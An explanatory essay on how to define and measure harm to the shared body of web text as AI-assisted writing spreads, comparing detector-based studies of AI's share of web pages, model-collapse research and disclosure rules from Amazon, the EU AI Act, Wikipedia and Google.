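# Choosing the unit of harm when AI-assisted writing is common on the web

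## What it means to harm a shared body of text

The information commons is the body of publicly readable text that people and AI systems draw on. It includes encyclopedia articles, news reports, forum threads, government notices, product pages and personal blogs. Most of these pages have an owner, but nobody owns the whole collection, which people rely on when they look up a drug dose or a tenancy rule. Since late 2022, when chatbots built on large language models (programs that produce text by predicting likely continuations) came into general use, AI has written or helped write a growing part of that text. Many people believe that this degrades the commons, but they disagree, often without noticing it, about the unit of harm, which is the thing they count to measure the damage. They may count pages that AI touched, pages that nobody checked, false statements, or the variety lost as texts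 become more alike. The choice matters because much AI-assisted writing is edited human prose, translation or summary, which many people regard as mostly benign.

### A commons that suffers from additions

Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, extended the study of commons from natural resources, such as fisheries and forests, to knowledge. They define a commons as a resource that a group of people share and that is subject to social dilemmas, in which what suits each member hurts the group. A fishery is "subtractive" because the fish that one boat catches are no longer available to others. Knowledge is mostly not subtractive, since reading a page takes nothing from other readers, and useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. Overuse is therefore a smaller worry for knowledge than for a fishery. Hess and Ostrom do list pollution and degradation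 among the typical threats to a knowledge commons, although they warn that problems may not carry over neatly from the physical environment.

Pollution harms a shared body of text by adding to it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes how generative AI makes derivative, low-quality text cheap to produce at great scale, and takes up the writer Erik Hoel's description of the result as a tragedy of the commons. In the textbook tragedy, each herder gains by putting one more animal on a common pasture, and the herds together ruin it. On the web, a publisher gains a little advertising revenue from one more page, and everyone who searches the web has more to sort through.

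*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) defines the "digital commons" more narrowly, as material in the public domain or under a free licence, along with the volunteers, archives and museums that look after it. Maintainers are worth including in the wider commons too, because a collection of text can stay online in full while the people who correct and update it gradually leave.

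### Harm that nobody can trace

Suppose 10,000 pages answer some common question and a reader opens one at random. If a publisher adds one worthless page, the reader has about a one in ten thousand chance of landing on it, which is too small to notice. If 5,000 publishers each add such a page, a third of the pages on the question are worthless. Yet no single publisher has made a difference that a reader could detect, and readers cannot tell which one is to blame.

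In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case with this structure. He first imagines a thousand torturers with one victim each. Every torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the effect of any single turn, but together the turns inflict severe pain. In the second version, each of the "Harmless Torturers" presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand victims' instruments. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

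Parfit holds that each torturer still acts just as wrongly, and he offers two explanations. Pain may be able to worsen by amounts too small to notice, in which case each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny increments that add up to a great deal. Or each may act wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. Parfit believes in imperceptible harms, but he prefers the group explanation because fewer people would dispute it. He also thinks that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where it is plausible that a person has harmed nobody if nobody has a complaint. When each of us can slightly affect millions of people, a lack of complaints does little to show that we have harmed nobody.

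Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds it hard to take seriously the idea of a pain that increases without feeling worse. He also refuses to divide the total harm equally among the contributors, because a person's share of the total does not measure what that person's act changed. He argues that many such cases contain a hidden threshold. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, only every twenty-fifth purchase triggers a new order. A customer who does not know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 birds to suffer, so the expected harm of a purchase is one bird's suffering. More generally, if *n* people act and the total harm *B* exceeds the total good *g*, each act has an expected value of (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative. Kagan grants that cases with no threshold need a more complicated treatment.

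The web probably contains both harms that have a threshold and harms that don't. The volunteers who check submissions to a small-language encyclopedia may cope with each extra dubious article until one too many makes them give up. A slow convergence of style across millions of pages has no obvious threshold. In either case, a publisher who points out that his own page hurt nobody does little to show whether such pages are harmful together.

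The analogy is imperfect because Parfit's button presses are all alike and all bad, whereas pages differ. A translated vaccination leaflet may improve the shared body of text, while a page of invented medical advice makes it worse. Parfit and Kagan give us grounds for adding up small effects, but they don't address which pages to include, and we have to decide that when we choose a unit of harm.

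### How far AI can take part in a text

Provenance here means whether and how much an AI system contributed to a text, regardless of what the text says. The table shows six degrees of AI involvement, using an imaginary guide to pruning apple trees as the example.

| Form | Example | Source of the wording | Source of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human text | A gardener writes the guide from her own notes. | The gardener | The gardener |
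| AI-edited text | She asks a model to correct the grammar and tighten the sentences. | Mostly the gardener | The gardener |
| Machine translation | A program turns her Swedish guide into English. | The program | The gardener |
| AI summary | A model condenses the guide to five sentences for another site. | The model | The gardener, if the summary is faithful |
| AI draft revised by a person | A model writes a guide from her headings; she checks each step and rewrites half of it. | Both | Both |
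| Unrevised generation | A site owner orders 400 gardening articles from a model and publishes them unread. | The model | The model |

The edited guide is AI-assisted text because a person wrote it and a model then changed it. AI-generated text is text whose wording comes mainly from a model. The translation and the summary are therefore AI-generated, even though every claim in them may come from the gardener. Whether a person checked the text is a separate question, so a machine translation that someone posts online without reading counts as both translation and unrevised generation.

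Researchers use the term "AI-generated" in different ways. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any text that a language model generated or revised. Its estimate that about 24 per cent of crawlable webpages contained such text in August 2026 therefore covers both the gardener's polished sentences and the 400 unread articles.

### What a measure has to fix

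A claim that some percentage of the web "is AI" is ambiguous unless the person making it specifies several things, most obviously what they are counting. If one website has 10,000 generated pages and 99 others have ten human-written pages each, 1 per cent of the websites are generated, but 91 per cent of the pages are. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) studies whole websites in which machine-generated text dominates, while Visokay and colleagues count pages. Counting words would give a third answer when a long human article contains a single generated paragraph.

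The percentage also depends on which texts are counted. Visokay and colleagues sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by an automated crawler, and keep only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. This sensibly removes login screens and menus, though it must also remove many short posts. The sample also excludes text the crawler cannot reach, such as posts on a members-only forum. Other researchers study only English pages or newspapers, so their percentages describe a narrower range of text.

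The share of AI-generated text also depends on whether it is measured in the stock, which is everything online at a given date, or the flow, which is what publishers newly put online in a period. Suppose an archive of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them AI-generated. The AI-generated share of the flow is 50 per cent every year, but its share of the stock is 8 per cent after one year, 14 per cent after two and 19 per cent after three. People who quote these two figures against each other may agree on the facts.

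The difference between stock and flow also appears in real data. Visokay and colleagues report that the firm Graphite found a roughly stable AI share among newly published English-language articles from early 2025 to early 2026. Over much the same period, the researchers' own estimate of the AI share in the stock of crawlable pages rose faster than before. The two findings are compatible, because a steady share among new articles can still raise the share in the stock. But in the imaginary archive the stock's share rises by less each year, so a steady share among new articles would not by itself explain an acceleration. Pages outside Graphite's set, or older pages whose owners have rewritten them with AI, may partly explain it. The stock seems the better guide to what readers can find, and the flow to what publishers are doing now, which a rule could change.

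A measure must also set how much each page counts. It can count every page equally, or it can use exposure weighting, which counts a page in proportion to how often people are likely to read it. Four hundred articles that nobody opens would count for a great deal under equal weighting but almost nothing under exposure weighting.

Finally, we need a baseline against which to compare the present web. The web before 2022 is the obvious candidate, and it works well for testing detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Visokay and colleagues use crawls from those years to measure how often their detectors wrongly flag human writing, assuming that AI text was then rare. The old web is a less convincing example of a healthy commons because it already held plenty of spam and machine translation. Mitra and colleagues cite research that found a "shocking" amount of machine-translated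 text on the web, with poor material more likely than good to end up in less widely used languages, probably to earn advertising revenue.

The alternative baseline is what people would write now if they had no AI. Nobody can observe that web, so researchers have to estimate it. Noroozian and colleagues report one attempt for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Six months after the release of ChatGPT, activity there had fallen by 25 per cent relative to counterparts in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is not officially available. Russian and Chinese programmers are an imperfect stand-in for users of an American site without ChatGPT, but the comparison at least helps separate the effect of AI from other changes, which a simple before-and-after count cannot do. This baseline can also reveal benefits from AI. For a language with few writers online, there may be no page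 at all without machine translation.

### Harms, indicators and the people affected

A harm is a change for the worse in somebody's situation. An indicator is something we can measure that tends to accompany the harm. Cloudiness in a lake, for example, is easy to measure and often accompanies dirty water, but spring floods cloud a lake with harmless silt, and clear water can carry bacteria. AI involvement in a text may be a similarly imperfect indicator of harm. An accurate AI translation adds to the count of AI-assisted texts without hurting anybody, and a person can write a dangerous falsehood unaided. Researchers also rarely see directly where a text came from, and Visokay and colleagues treat the output of their detectors as an imperfect indicator of its origin. Concluding that a page damaged the commons because a detector flagged it therefore requires two inferences, first that AI was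 involved and then that the page did harm, and either can be wrong.

Readers, writers and developers who train language models on the web may all be harmed. Readers may come to believe false things, or spend longer finding out what is true. Mitra and colleagues add that readers lose a way to judge how much care went into an article, since length and polish are no longer evidence of care when a long, well-organised article takes almost no effort to produce. Writers lose too, because careful work no longer looks different from careless work. They may also have fewer visitors and less reason to contribute, and those who maintain shared collections have more to check. Noroozian and colleagues point out that synthetic text often looks convincing even when it contains serious errors, so finding such text takes time that small communities do not have. Both teams warn developers of "model collapse",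 a decline in models that learn from the output of earlier models. The interests of these groups can differ, because an accurate generated article may serve its reader well and still make the next model's training data more repetitive.

People who worry about the commons have broadly four units of harm to choose from. They can count AI involvement, meaning any text that a model helped to produce, however slightly. They can count unrevised generation, meaning text that went online without a person checking or changing it. They can also count false statements, whoever or whatever produced them, or measure lost diversity, the degree to which the texts in a collection have become more alike in content or style. The first two units describe how a text was produced, so they are indicators of harm. False statements and lost diversity are closer to the harms themselves, though a false statement that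 nobody reads has not yet misled anyone.

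## Counting text by whether AI was involved

Most published figures about AI on the web give the share of some set of texts that a model wrote or revised. One reason is that software can check far more text than people can. Visokay and colleagues report that their main detector processes 30 texts a second. At that rate, their sample of 5.1 million pages takes about two days, while no team of fact-checkers could get through it in years. There is also an argument in principle for caring where a text came from, whatever it says.

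### The case for counting origin

Counting false statements requires deciding which statements are false, and well-informed people disagree on many subjects, such as how a minimum wage affects employment. Whether a model helped write a page is a fact about the page's history, which may be hard to find out but doesn't depend on anyone's politics. A regulator who limits text based on whether AI helped write it therefore gains no power to rule on what is true, which is a large advantage wherever people distrust the regulator.

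The unit also applies one standard to every subject, so a generated recipe and a generated election report each count as one page. In practice, how evenly pages are counted depends on the detector. On benchmark texts of known origin, the main detector used by Visokay and colleagues caught 72.5 per cent of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36.3 per cent of AI-generated texts in other languages. Pangram (2026), the company that makes the detector, says a newer commercial version raises fewer false alarms on English by non-native writers, so earlier versions presumably treated those writers worse.

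Readers may also care about origin for its own sake. A first-person account of chemotherapy loses its point if nobody went through the treatment, even if the medical details are accurate. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, know of no conclusive finding. The judges had already chosen the story, so the dispute is about its origin rather than its quality.

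Evidence about ordinary readers is more indirect. The Axios article *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* cites a survey in which 20 per cent of users called AI summaries in search results extremely or very useful, and only 6 per cent said they trusted them a lot. People with so little trust in these summaries would probably like to know when a similar system wrote a web page, but answers about search summaries can't establish that.

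### What happens when models learn from models

Developers who train language models on web text have a reason to care whether AI wrote it, even when it is true and well written. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a data set of the same size, trained a second model on that output, and so on. Later models were worse at predicting genuine Wikipedia text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

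Rare content disappears first because a random sample can miss it, while common content appears many times in every sample. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 sentences never mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model that learns only from such a sample will hardly ever mention the disease, and the next model in the chain has no other source of information about it.

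In the harshest version of the experiment, each model learned only from the output of the one before. The web is different, since many old pages stay online while publishers add new ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations. Their models deteriorated when each new data set replaced the last, but not when the researchers kept the human data and added each round of synthetic data to it. They also proved that for linear regression, a simple statistical method, the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates this way.

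A simpler case shows why. Suppose each model estimates the average of some quantity from a batch of data, with a random sampling error of variance *v*. If every batch replaces the previous one, each generation adds a fresh error, and the variance after *n* generations is *nv*. If the batches accumulate, the *n*th batch makes up 1/*n* of the data, so it adds only *v*/*n*² to the variance. The total is *v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds about 1.64*v*. After ten generations, the variance is 10*v* with replacement and 1.55*v* with accumulation.

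By then, 90 per cent of the accumulated data are synthetic, but that figure alone doesn't show that the error was small. The later models do well because they are still trained on the original human text. Shumailov and colleagues also found minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in every generation.

The reply has limits, because accumulating data cancels out random errors but not systematic ones. If models consistently mention the rare disease too seldom, adding more of their text will not correct the shortfall. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that, in a regression setting, even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Accumulation also helps only if developers can obtain the human text, and Axios reports that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, now block Common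 Crawl.

Another worry is that people will stop adding new knowledge to the web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* quotes Dan Klein, a professor at Berkeley, who says that models owe their abilities to information people put online without them, and asks what models will learn from if people stop. A generated guide to pruning apple trees may be accurate, but it contains no new observations of trees, and accumulating old human text doesn't supply them either. Yet counting AI involvement is a poor way to measure this loss, because a botanist's report of new field measurements would count as AI text if a model polished the prose. On the evidence so far, the training argument gives developers a good reason to label and preserve human text, but it is a weaker reason to treat a rising share of AI text as harm in itself.

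### Three studies and what they count

Studies of AI writing on the web count different things. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages. Visokay and colleagues found 24 per cent for pages in all languages and 32.8 per cent for pages in English. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026, gives about 50 per cent.

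| | Pew Research Center | Visokay and colleagues | Graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | English-language pages in the July 2026 crawl | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 crawl | English articles and listicles of at least 100 words |
| Stock or flow | Stock | Stock | Flow |
| Sample | 10,000 pages per crawl | 5.1 million pages over 71 crawls | 55,400 pages |
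| What counts as AI | A score of 0.2 or more from one detector | Any generated or edited text, estimated with two detectors | Most of the text AI-written or AI-assisted, averaged over three detectors |
| Correction for detector errors | None | For false positives and for misses | For false positives only |
| Share | 10% (35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release) | About 24% (32.8% of English-only pages) | About 50% |

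Graphite's figure is the highest, even though its criterion is in one way the strictest, since it counts an article only if most of the text looks AI-generated. The figure is probably higher because Graphite measures new articles rather than all existing ones. The share reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent within two, then levelled off. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps clients attract readers through search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though no obvious interest in a high or low figure.

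Pew Research Center also reports that 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. This figure is closer to a flow, and it is in line with a separate study of newly archived websites. However, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a date that a program can read, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset. If undated pages followed the same pattern, and the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of older pages, an overall figure of 10 per cent would mean that about a quarter of the archive dates from after ChatGPT's release. If the recent part is larger than that, AI text must be less common on undated recent pages than on dated ones.

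All these shares are far below the 90 per cent of online content that AI was forecast to generate by 2026. Axios attributes that forecast to a 2022 report from Europol, the European police agency.

### From flagged pages to a share of pages

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI helped to write. Let *p* be the true share and *q* the flagged share. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of AI-involved texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The flagged pages consist of the AI-involved pages it catches and the human pages it gets wrong:

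*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 72.5 per cent and flags 20 per cent of pages. If its false-positive rate is 4.5 per cent, the true share of AI-involved pages is (20 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or 22.8 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 pages, the detector would catch about 165 of the 228 AI-involved pages and wrongly flag about 35 of the 772 human pages. If the false-positive rate is 9 per cent, the same 200 flags imply a true share of 17.3 per cent.

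Both false-positive rates are realistic. Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector on pages from before 2022, and it wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual pages. With both kinds of page counted together, the rate was at least 9 per cent in the groups of sites they report. The detector had wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the benchmark texts on which the researchers set its threshold. Its mistakes cluster within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. To check that these were mistakes, the researchers ran a newer commercial detector from the same company on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the first detector had flagged.

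Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody has a large collection of current web pages whose origin is known. Visokay and colleagues use a statistical model that starts from benchmark results and adjusts the estimate using the web data. The largest difference they report between the detector's sensitivity and its false-positive rate on English pages is 0.97. Sensitivity can't be lower than that difference, so their model's estimate must be at least 0.97 for the years before 2022. The downward shift they estimate for later years brings it to roughly 0.93. If the detector catches only 72.5 per cent of AI text on today's web, as it does on the benchmarks, the true share of English pages with AI text is higher than they report.

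### Why two studies of the same archive disagree

Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues both sample Common Crawl and use Open Pangram, a freely available detector that scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). Pew flags 10 per cent of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues flag 32.8 per cent. The month between their latest crawls explains little of this gap, since Visokay and colleagues' English-only figure was rising by about 11 percentage points a year.

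A strict threshold at Pew doesn't seem to be the reason. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a detector of the same family and treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated. Pew's threshold of 0.2 is near the bottom of the edited range, so it should include a good deal of lightly edited text. Visokay and colleagues do seem to flag pages more readily. They flagged 4.5 per cent of old English-language pages, compared with about 1 per cent in Pew's data. Part of the difference arises because they deliberately oversampled well-connected sites, but their rate is still roughly 3 per cent when the groups of sites are weighted by their share of all pages.

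The two teams also give the detector different text. Pew uses all the body text that Common Crawl extracts from a page, whereas Visokay and colleagues first use a tool to remove menus and other text outside the main content. A generated article may get a lower score when it is analyzed with human-written menus, cookie notices and footers than when it is analyzed alone. The effect could be considerable, because Pangram trained the detector on passages of at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the menus on some pages could take up much of that length.

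Which pages are eligible probably matters even more. Over the whole archive, only 58 per cent of captured pages pass the 500-character minimum that Visokay and colleagues set. The definition of an English page may matter too. If Pew's English pages include those that mix English with another language, Pew's figure should be compared with an average of the English-only figure and the 20.2 per cent that Visokay and colleagues find on bilingual pages. Weighted by the number of pages, that average is 27.6 per cent. If we also assume that the excluded short pages contain no AI text, the share across English and bilingual pages of all lengths falls to about 16 per cent. That assumption is probably too generous, because Visokay and colleagues find a share of 15 per cent even on the shortest pages they include. If the excluded pages were similar, the average would fall only to about 22 per cent.

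Weighting explains little of the difference between the two studies' figures, because both aim to count every page equally. Pew uses a simple random sample, while Visokay and colleagues oversample rare kinds of page and then weight them back to their true numbers. Correcting for detector errors also explains little. Pew's figure is 10 per cent of pages flagged. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it rises to 12.6 per cent if the detector's sensitivity is 0.725 and hardly changes if it is 0.93.

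On the most favourable assumptions, then, the gap shrinks from 23 points to between 3 and 6. The menus could account for the rest. If the true share among all pages were 16 per cent, Pew's procedure would need a sensitivity of only 57 per cent to flag 10 per cent of them, as it did. But nobody has measured its sensitivity on text that includes menus. Visokay and colleagues also tried to reconcile the figures. They estimate that their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 per cent of all English-language captures without text extraction, and they say that this range "brackets" Pew's 10 per cent, although 10 per cent falls below it. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

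The minimum number of characters a page must contain can matter more to these figures than anything about AI. The 32.8 per cent figure covers English pages with a reasonable amount of prose, while Pew's 10 per cent covers whatever English-language pages a crawler picks up, including many with little to read.

### How much depends on one detector

Visokay and colleagues used a second detector, Binoculars, to check the first on pages containing English. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models and needs no labelled examples, so its mistakes should differ from the first detector's. It caught between 34 and 73 per cent of AI-involved texts on benchmarks, but hardly did better than chance on web pages. In the fitted model for the years before 2022, its sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by about 0.01 on average, and in some groups of pages the difference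 was negative. When the difference is zero, the detector flags human and AI text at the same rate and the correction formula divides by zero.

The researchers allow for some improvement in Binoculars after 2022, but their figures still imply that it catches fewer than one AI-involved page in five. In the most recent crawls, it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages Open Pangram flagged. Their overall estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram, and so does Pew's. Pew checked a sample of 62,370 pages with a commercial detector, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96 per cent of them. Most pages look human to both programs, so chance alone would produce high agreement. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The commercial detector is also a Pangram product, so the check can't reveal mistakes the company's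 detectors share.

The published margin of error around the 24 per cent estimate, from 22.9 to 24.4, does not include uncertainty about how the detector's false-positive rate changed over time. A rise in flagged pages could mean that there is more AI text, or that the detector misjudges more human pages as the web changes. Visokay and colleagues assume that the false-positive rate changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. In a pilot study they let the rate drift gradually. This model fitted the data about as well, but the final estimate ranged from 9 to 22 per cent depending on how much drift they allowed. They describe the final estimate as conditional on their assumption of a single change.

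The increase in AI text is much less doubtful. Over the same years, Pew Research Center counted features common in AI writing, without using a detector. Between January 2023 and January 2026, em dashes per 10,000 words roughly doubled, and phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Fashions in writing also spread among humans, so these counts don't measure the AI share, but they are evidence that it has grown.

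Comparisons between kinds of page are also more reliable than estimates of the overall level of AI text. Both studies find AI text on commercial (.com) sites about twice as often as on .org sites, and far less often on university and government sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate the shares at 29.5 per cent for .com, 14.6 for .org, 6.1 for .edu and 5.8 for .gov. The difference is partly due to .com pages being more often in English. When they gave every group the same mix of languages, page lengths and positions in the web's network of links, the .com share fell to 26.4 per cent and the .gov share rose to 7.5.

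The difference between languages is also large, but its size is less certain. The AI share of English-only pages exceeded that of pages with no English by 0.6 percentage points in February 2023 and by 15.8 points in August 2026, when the share for pages with no English was 17.0 per cent. Other reasonable versions of the model give estimates from 13.3 to 18.4 per cent for that last figure. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages for which the researchers had no test data. English has a higher AI share in every version that lets the share change over time, but the figure for other languages averages detectors' successes and failures across languages as different as Japanese and Spanish.

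### A corrected comma and a fabricated article

The main objection to this unit is that it counts an article in which AI corrected a comma the same as one it fabricated. The gardener's polished guide adds as much to the total as a page of invented advice on drug doses. Using AI to edit existing text, as she did, is common. Pangram cites a study by OpenAI in which two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify text the user had supplied. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon, told Axios that human and AI writing are now "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". If he is right, a yes-or-no count will include a large part of ordinary writing, and a rising total will become a weaker measure of harm.

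Defenders of the unit can reply that AI involvement comes in degrees, which a detector can score. Pangram collected nine edits of each of 200 human-written texts, using suggestions from the writing program Grammarly. Texts edited with "Fix any mistakes" scored close to human writing, while those edited with "Make it more detailed" scored higher. The gardener's corrected commas would therefore probably not count under Pew's threshold. Other detectors go further. *MixDetect* (2026) scores single words, so a long human-written article need not be counted as AI writing because of one generated paragraph.

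A degree score measures how much of the wording came from a model. This solves the problem with the comma but not the one with the fabricated article, because an ideal detector would give the machine translation of the gardener's guide about the same score as the invented advice on drug doses.

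## Counting text published without human revision

The translated pruning guide and the invented advice on drug doses may still differ in whether anyone who understood the subject read them before publication. People who count text published without human revision think this difference matters most. In their view, a publisher who checks a model's draft and takes responsibility for it has done what readers have always expected of publishers, but posting the draft unread leaves everyone else to check it.

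### Cheap to produce, slow to check

The case for this unit starts from the time it takes to produce text. Suppose a person needs three hours to write a gardening article, a site owner needs one minute to generate one with a model, and a knowledgeable volunteer needs 20 minutes to check either. The table shows how many full-time volunteers it takes to keep up with one full-time producer.

| Way of producing an article | Minutes to produce | Minutes to check | Volunteers needed per producer |
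|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | 180 | 20 | 0.11 |
| A model writes it and nobody reads it | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| A model writes it and the site owner checks it | 21 | 20 | 0.95 |

One volunteer can keep up with nine human writers, but it takes 20 volunteers to keep up with one person who publishes unread drafts. If the site owner has to check each draft first, one volunteer is again enough. Review before publication therefore catches errors and also slows the publisher to roughly the speed at which other people can check, even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

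Checking a text once, before publication, also takes less total time than having every reader check it. The owner of 400 articles needs about 133 hours to check them. If each article has 50 readers and they all check it, they spend about 6,700 hours in total. Most readers won't check, and will risk being wrong.

These figures are invented, and the argument weakens if checking becomes faster. If software cut checking time to two minutes, two volunteers could keep up with the careless site owner. A separate argument, about responsibility, does not depend on checking speed. When nobody has read a text, nobody has judged it fit to publish, and a reader it misleads has no one to ask for an explanation.

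Counting unrevised text has a clear advantage over counting AI involvement, because it leaves out most of the writing that people regard as benign, such as the gardener's corrected guide. It still includes some harmless text. A weather service that turns reliable measurements into a daily forecast for each of 5,000 villages publishes 5,000 unrevised pages a day. Defenders can reply that someone tested the system and is responsible for it, but that changes the unit from unchecked pages to unchecked processes, and a content farm could say that it tested its system too.

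### Where companies and legislators draw the line

Amazon's *Content Guidelines* apply to Kindle Direct Publishing, the company's self-publishing service. Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated text in a new or republished book. Text counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", and so does a translation that an AI tool made. If the author wrote the text and used AI only to refine it, check it for errors or suggest ideas, Amazon calls it AI-assisted, and the author need not mention it. (In 2023 the company also cut the number of new titles a user can add to three a day, Publishers Weekly reported.)

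Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required businesses and other professional users to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as public health, politics or consumer safety. They do not have to label text that has been through human review or editorial control if someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

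The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains these terms. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the text's substance. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, which include fact-checking. Correcting spelling or grammar counts as neither. Editorial responsibility means that a person bears ultimate legal responsibility for publication. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after the reviewer has signed off.

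Suppliers of AI systems must also put a machine-readable mark in what their systems generate, except where a system only assists with standard editing. This duty begins on 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules. Companies that do not sign it must show compliance by other means.

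The two sets of rules lead to different results if a small publisher releases a vaccination guide both as a Kindle book and on its own website, and accepts editorial responsibility for it.

| How the publisher makes the guide | Amazon: disclose? | EU: label? | Unrevised generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes it, a model corrects her grammar, and she rereads it | No | No | No |
| A model writes it; a doctor checks every claim and rewrites half | Yes | No | No |
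| A model writes it; a doctor checks every claim and changes nothing | Yes | No | No |
| A model writes it; an assistant corrects the spelling | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| A model writes it and nobody reads it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon's rule depends on who created the text, while the EU's depends on who reviewed it. If a doctor carefully checks the text, the publisher must still tell Amazon the same thing but no longer has to label the text under EU law. The fourth row shows a weakness in counting only unrevised text, because if any human change removes a text from the count, running a spell-checker is enough to remove it. The EU's rule seems better here, since the cost argument is about checking claims.

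Wikipedia and Google use different criteria. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators skip the usual discussion and delete pages that a language model wrote and no person reviewed. They look for traces that a reviewer would have removed, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that do not exist. Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have forbidden "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help people. The policy applies however the pages were made, so 10,000 worthless pages written by people break it, and a single unread AI article probably doesn't. Google's rule is therefore closest to the cost argument, which is about volume, but it doesn't depend on who checked the pages.

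### Websites that consist mostly of generated text

Nobody has counted unrevised pages directly. The closest measure is a count of mostly generated websites in *DeGenTWeb*. *DeGenTWeb* sampled nearly 1.3 million sites that Common Crawl archived between January 2020 and July 2026. The researchers extracted each page's main text and kept English pages with at least 200 tokens of ordinary prose, excluding pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the same site. Only the 117,069 sites with at least 15 such pages qualified, so the results don't cover very small sites or sites with little prose.

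The researchers then ran the detector Binoculars on 15 pages per site and gave the spread of scores to a simple classifier, which decided whether the site looked generated. They had trained the classifier on sites archived in 2014 and on copies of such sites in which a model had written a new main text for every page. In nine out of ten trials, it mislabelled no more than 0.12 per cent of the 2014 sites and missed no more than 1.5 per cent of the generated ones. They also tried it on 328 sites where a model had rewritten the original human text. In nearly all trials, it wrongly labelled at most three of these as generated, so it seems to separate polished human writing from generated text, which a count of AI involvement does not do.

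Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars hardly did better than chance on web pages. Combining 15 pages from each site helps a weak detector, because its correct judgements come to outnumber its mistakes. The classifier missed up to 15.2 per cent of generated sites with one page per site, compared with 1.5 per cent with 15. But combining pages can't help a detector that guesses at random. Better evidence that Binoculars works here comes from 883 sites that the method labelled as generated and that had archived pages from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged 5.4 per cent of the earlier pages and 65.3 per cent of the later ones. If a site's topic or layout had misled the detector, it would probably have done so in both periods. Binoculars therefore seems to detect something real on these sites, although it had already found a strong signal on them.

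The researchers classified 8,526 of the Common Crawl sites, or 7.3 per cent, as mostly generated. If the method wrongly labelled 0.12 per cent of the sites that were not mostly generated, about 130 of the 8,526 would be mistakes, which hardly affects the figure. The share is much higher among newer sites. It rose from 2.0 per cent of sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0 per cent in the first half of 2025, and was 20.9 per cent in the first half of 2026.

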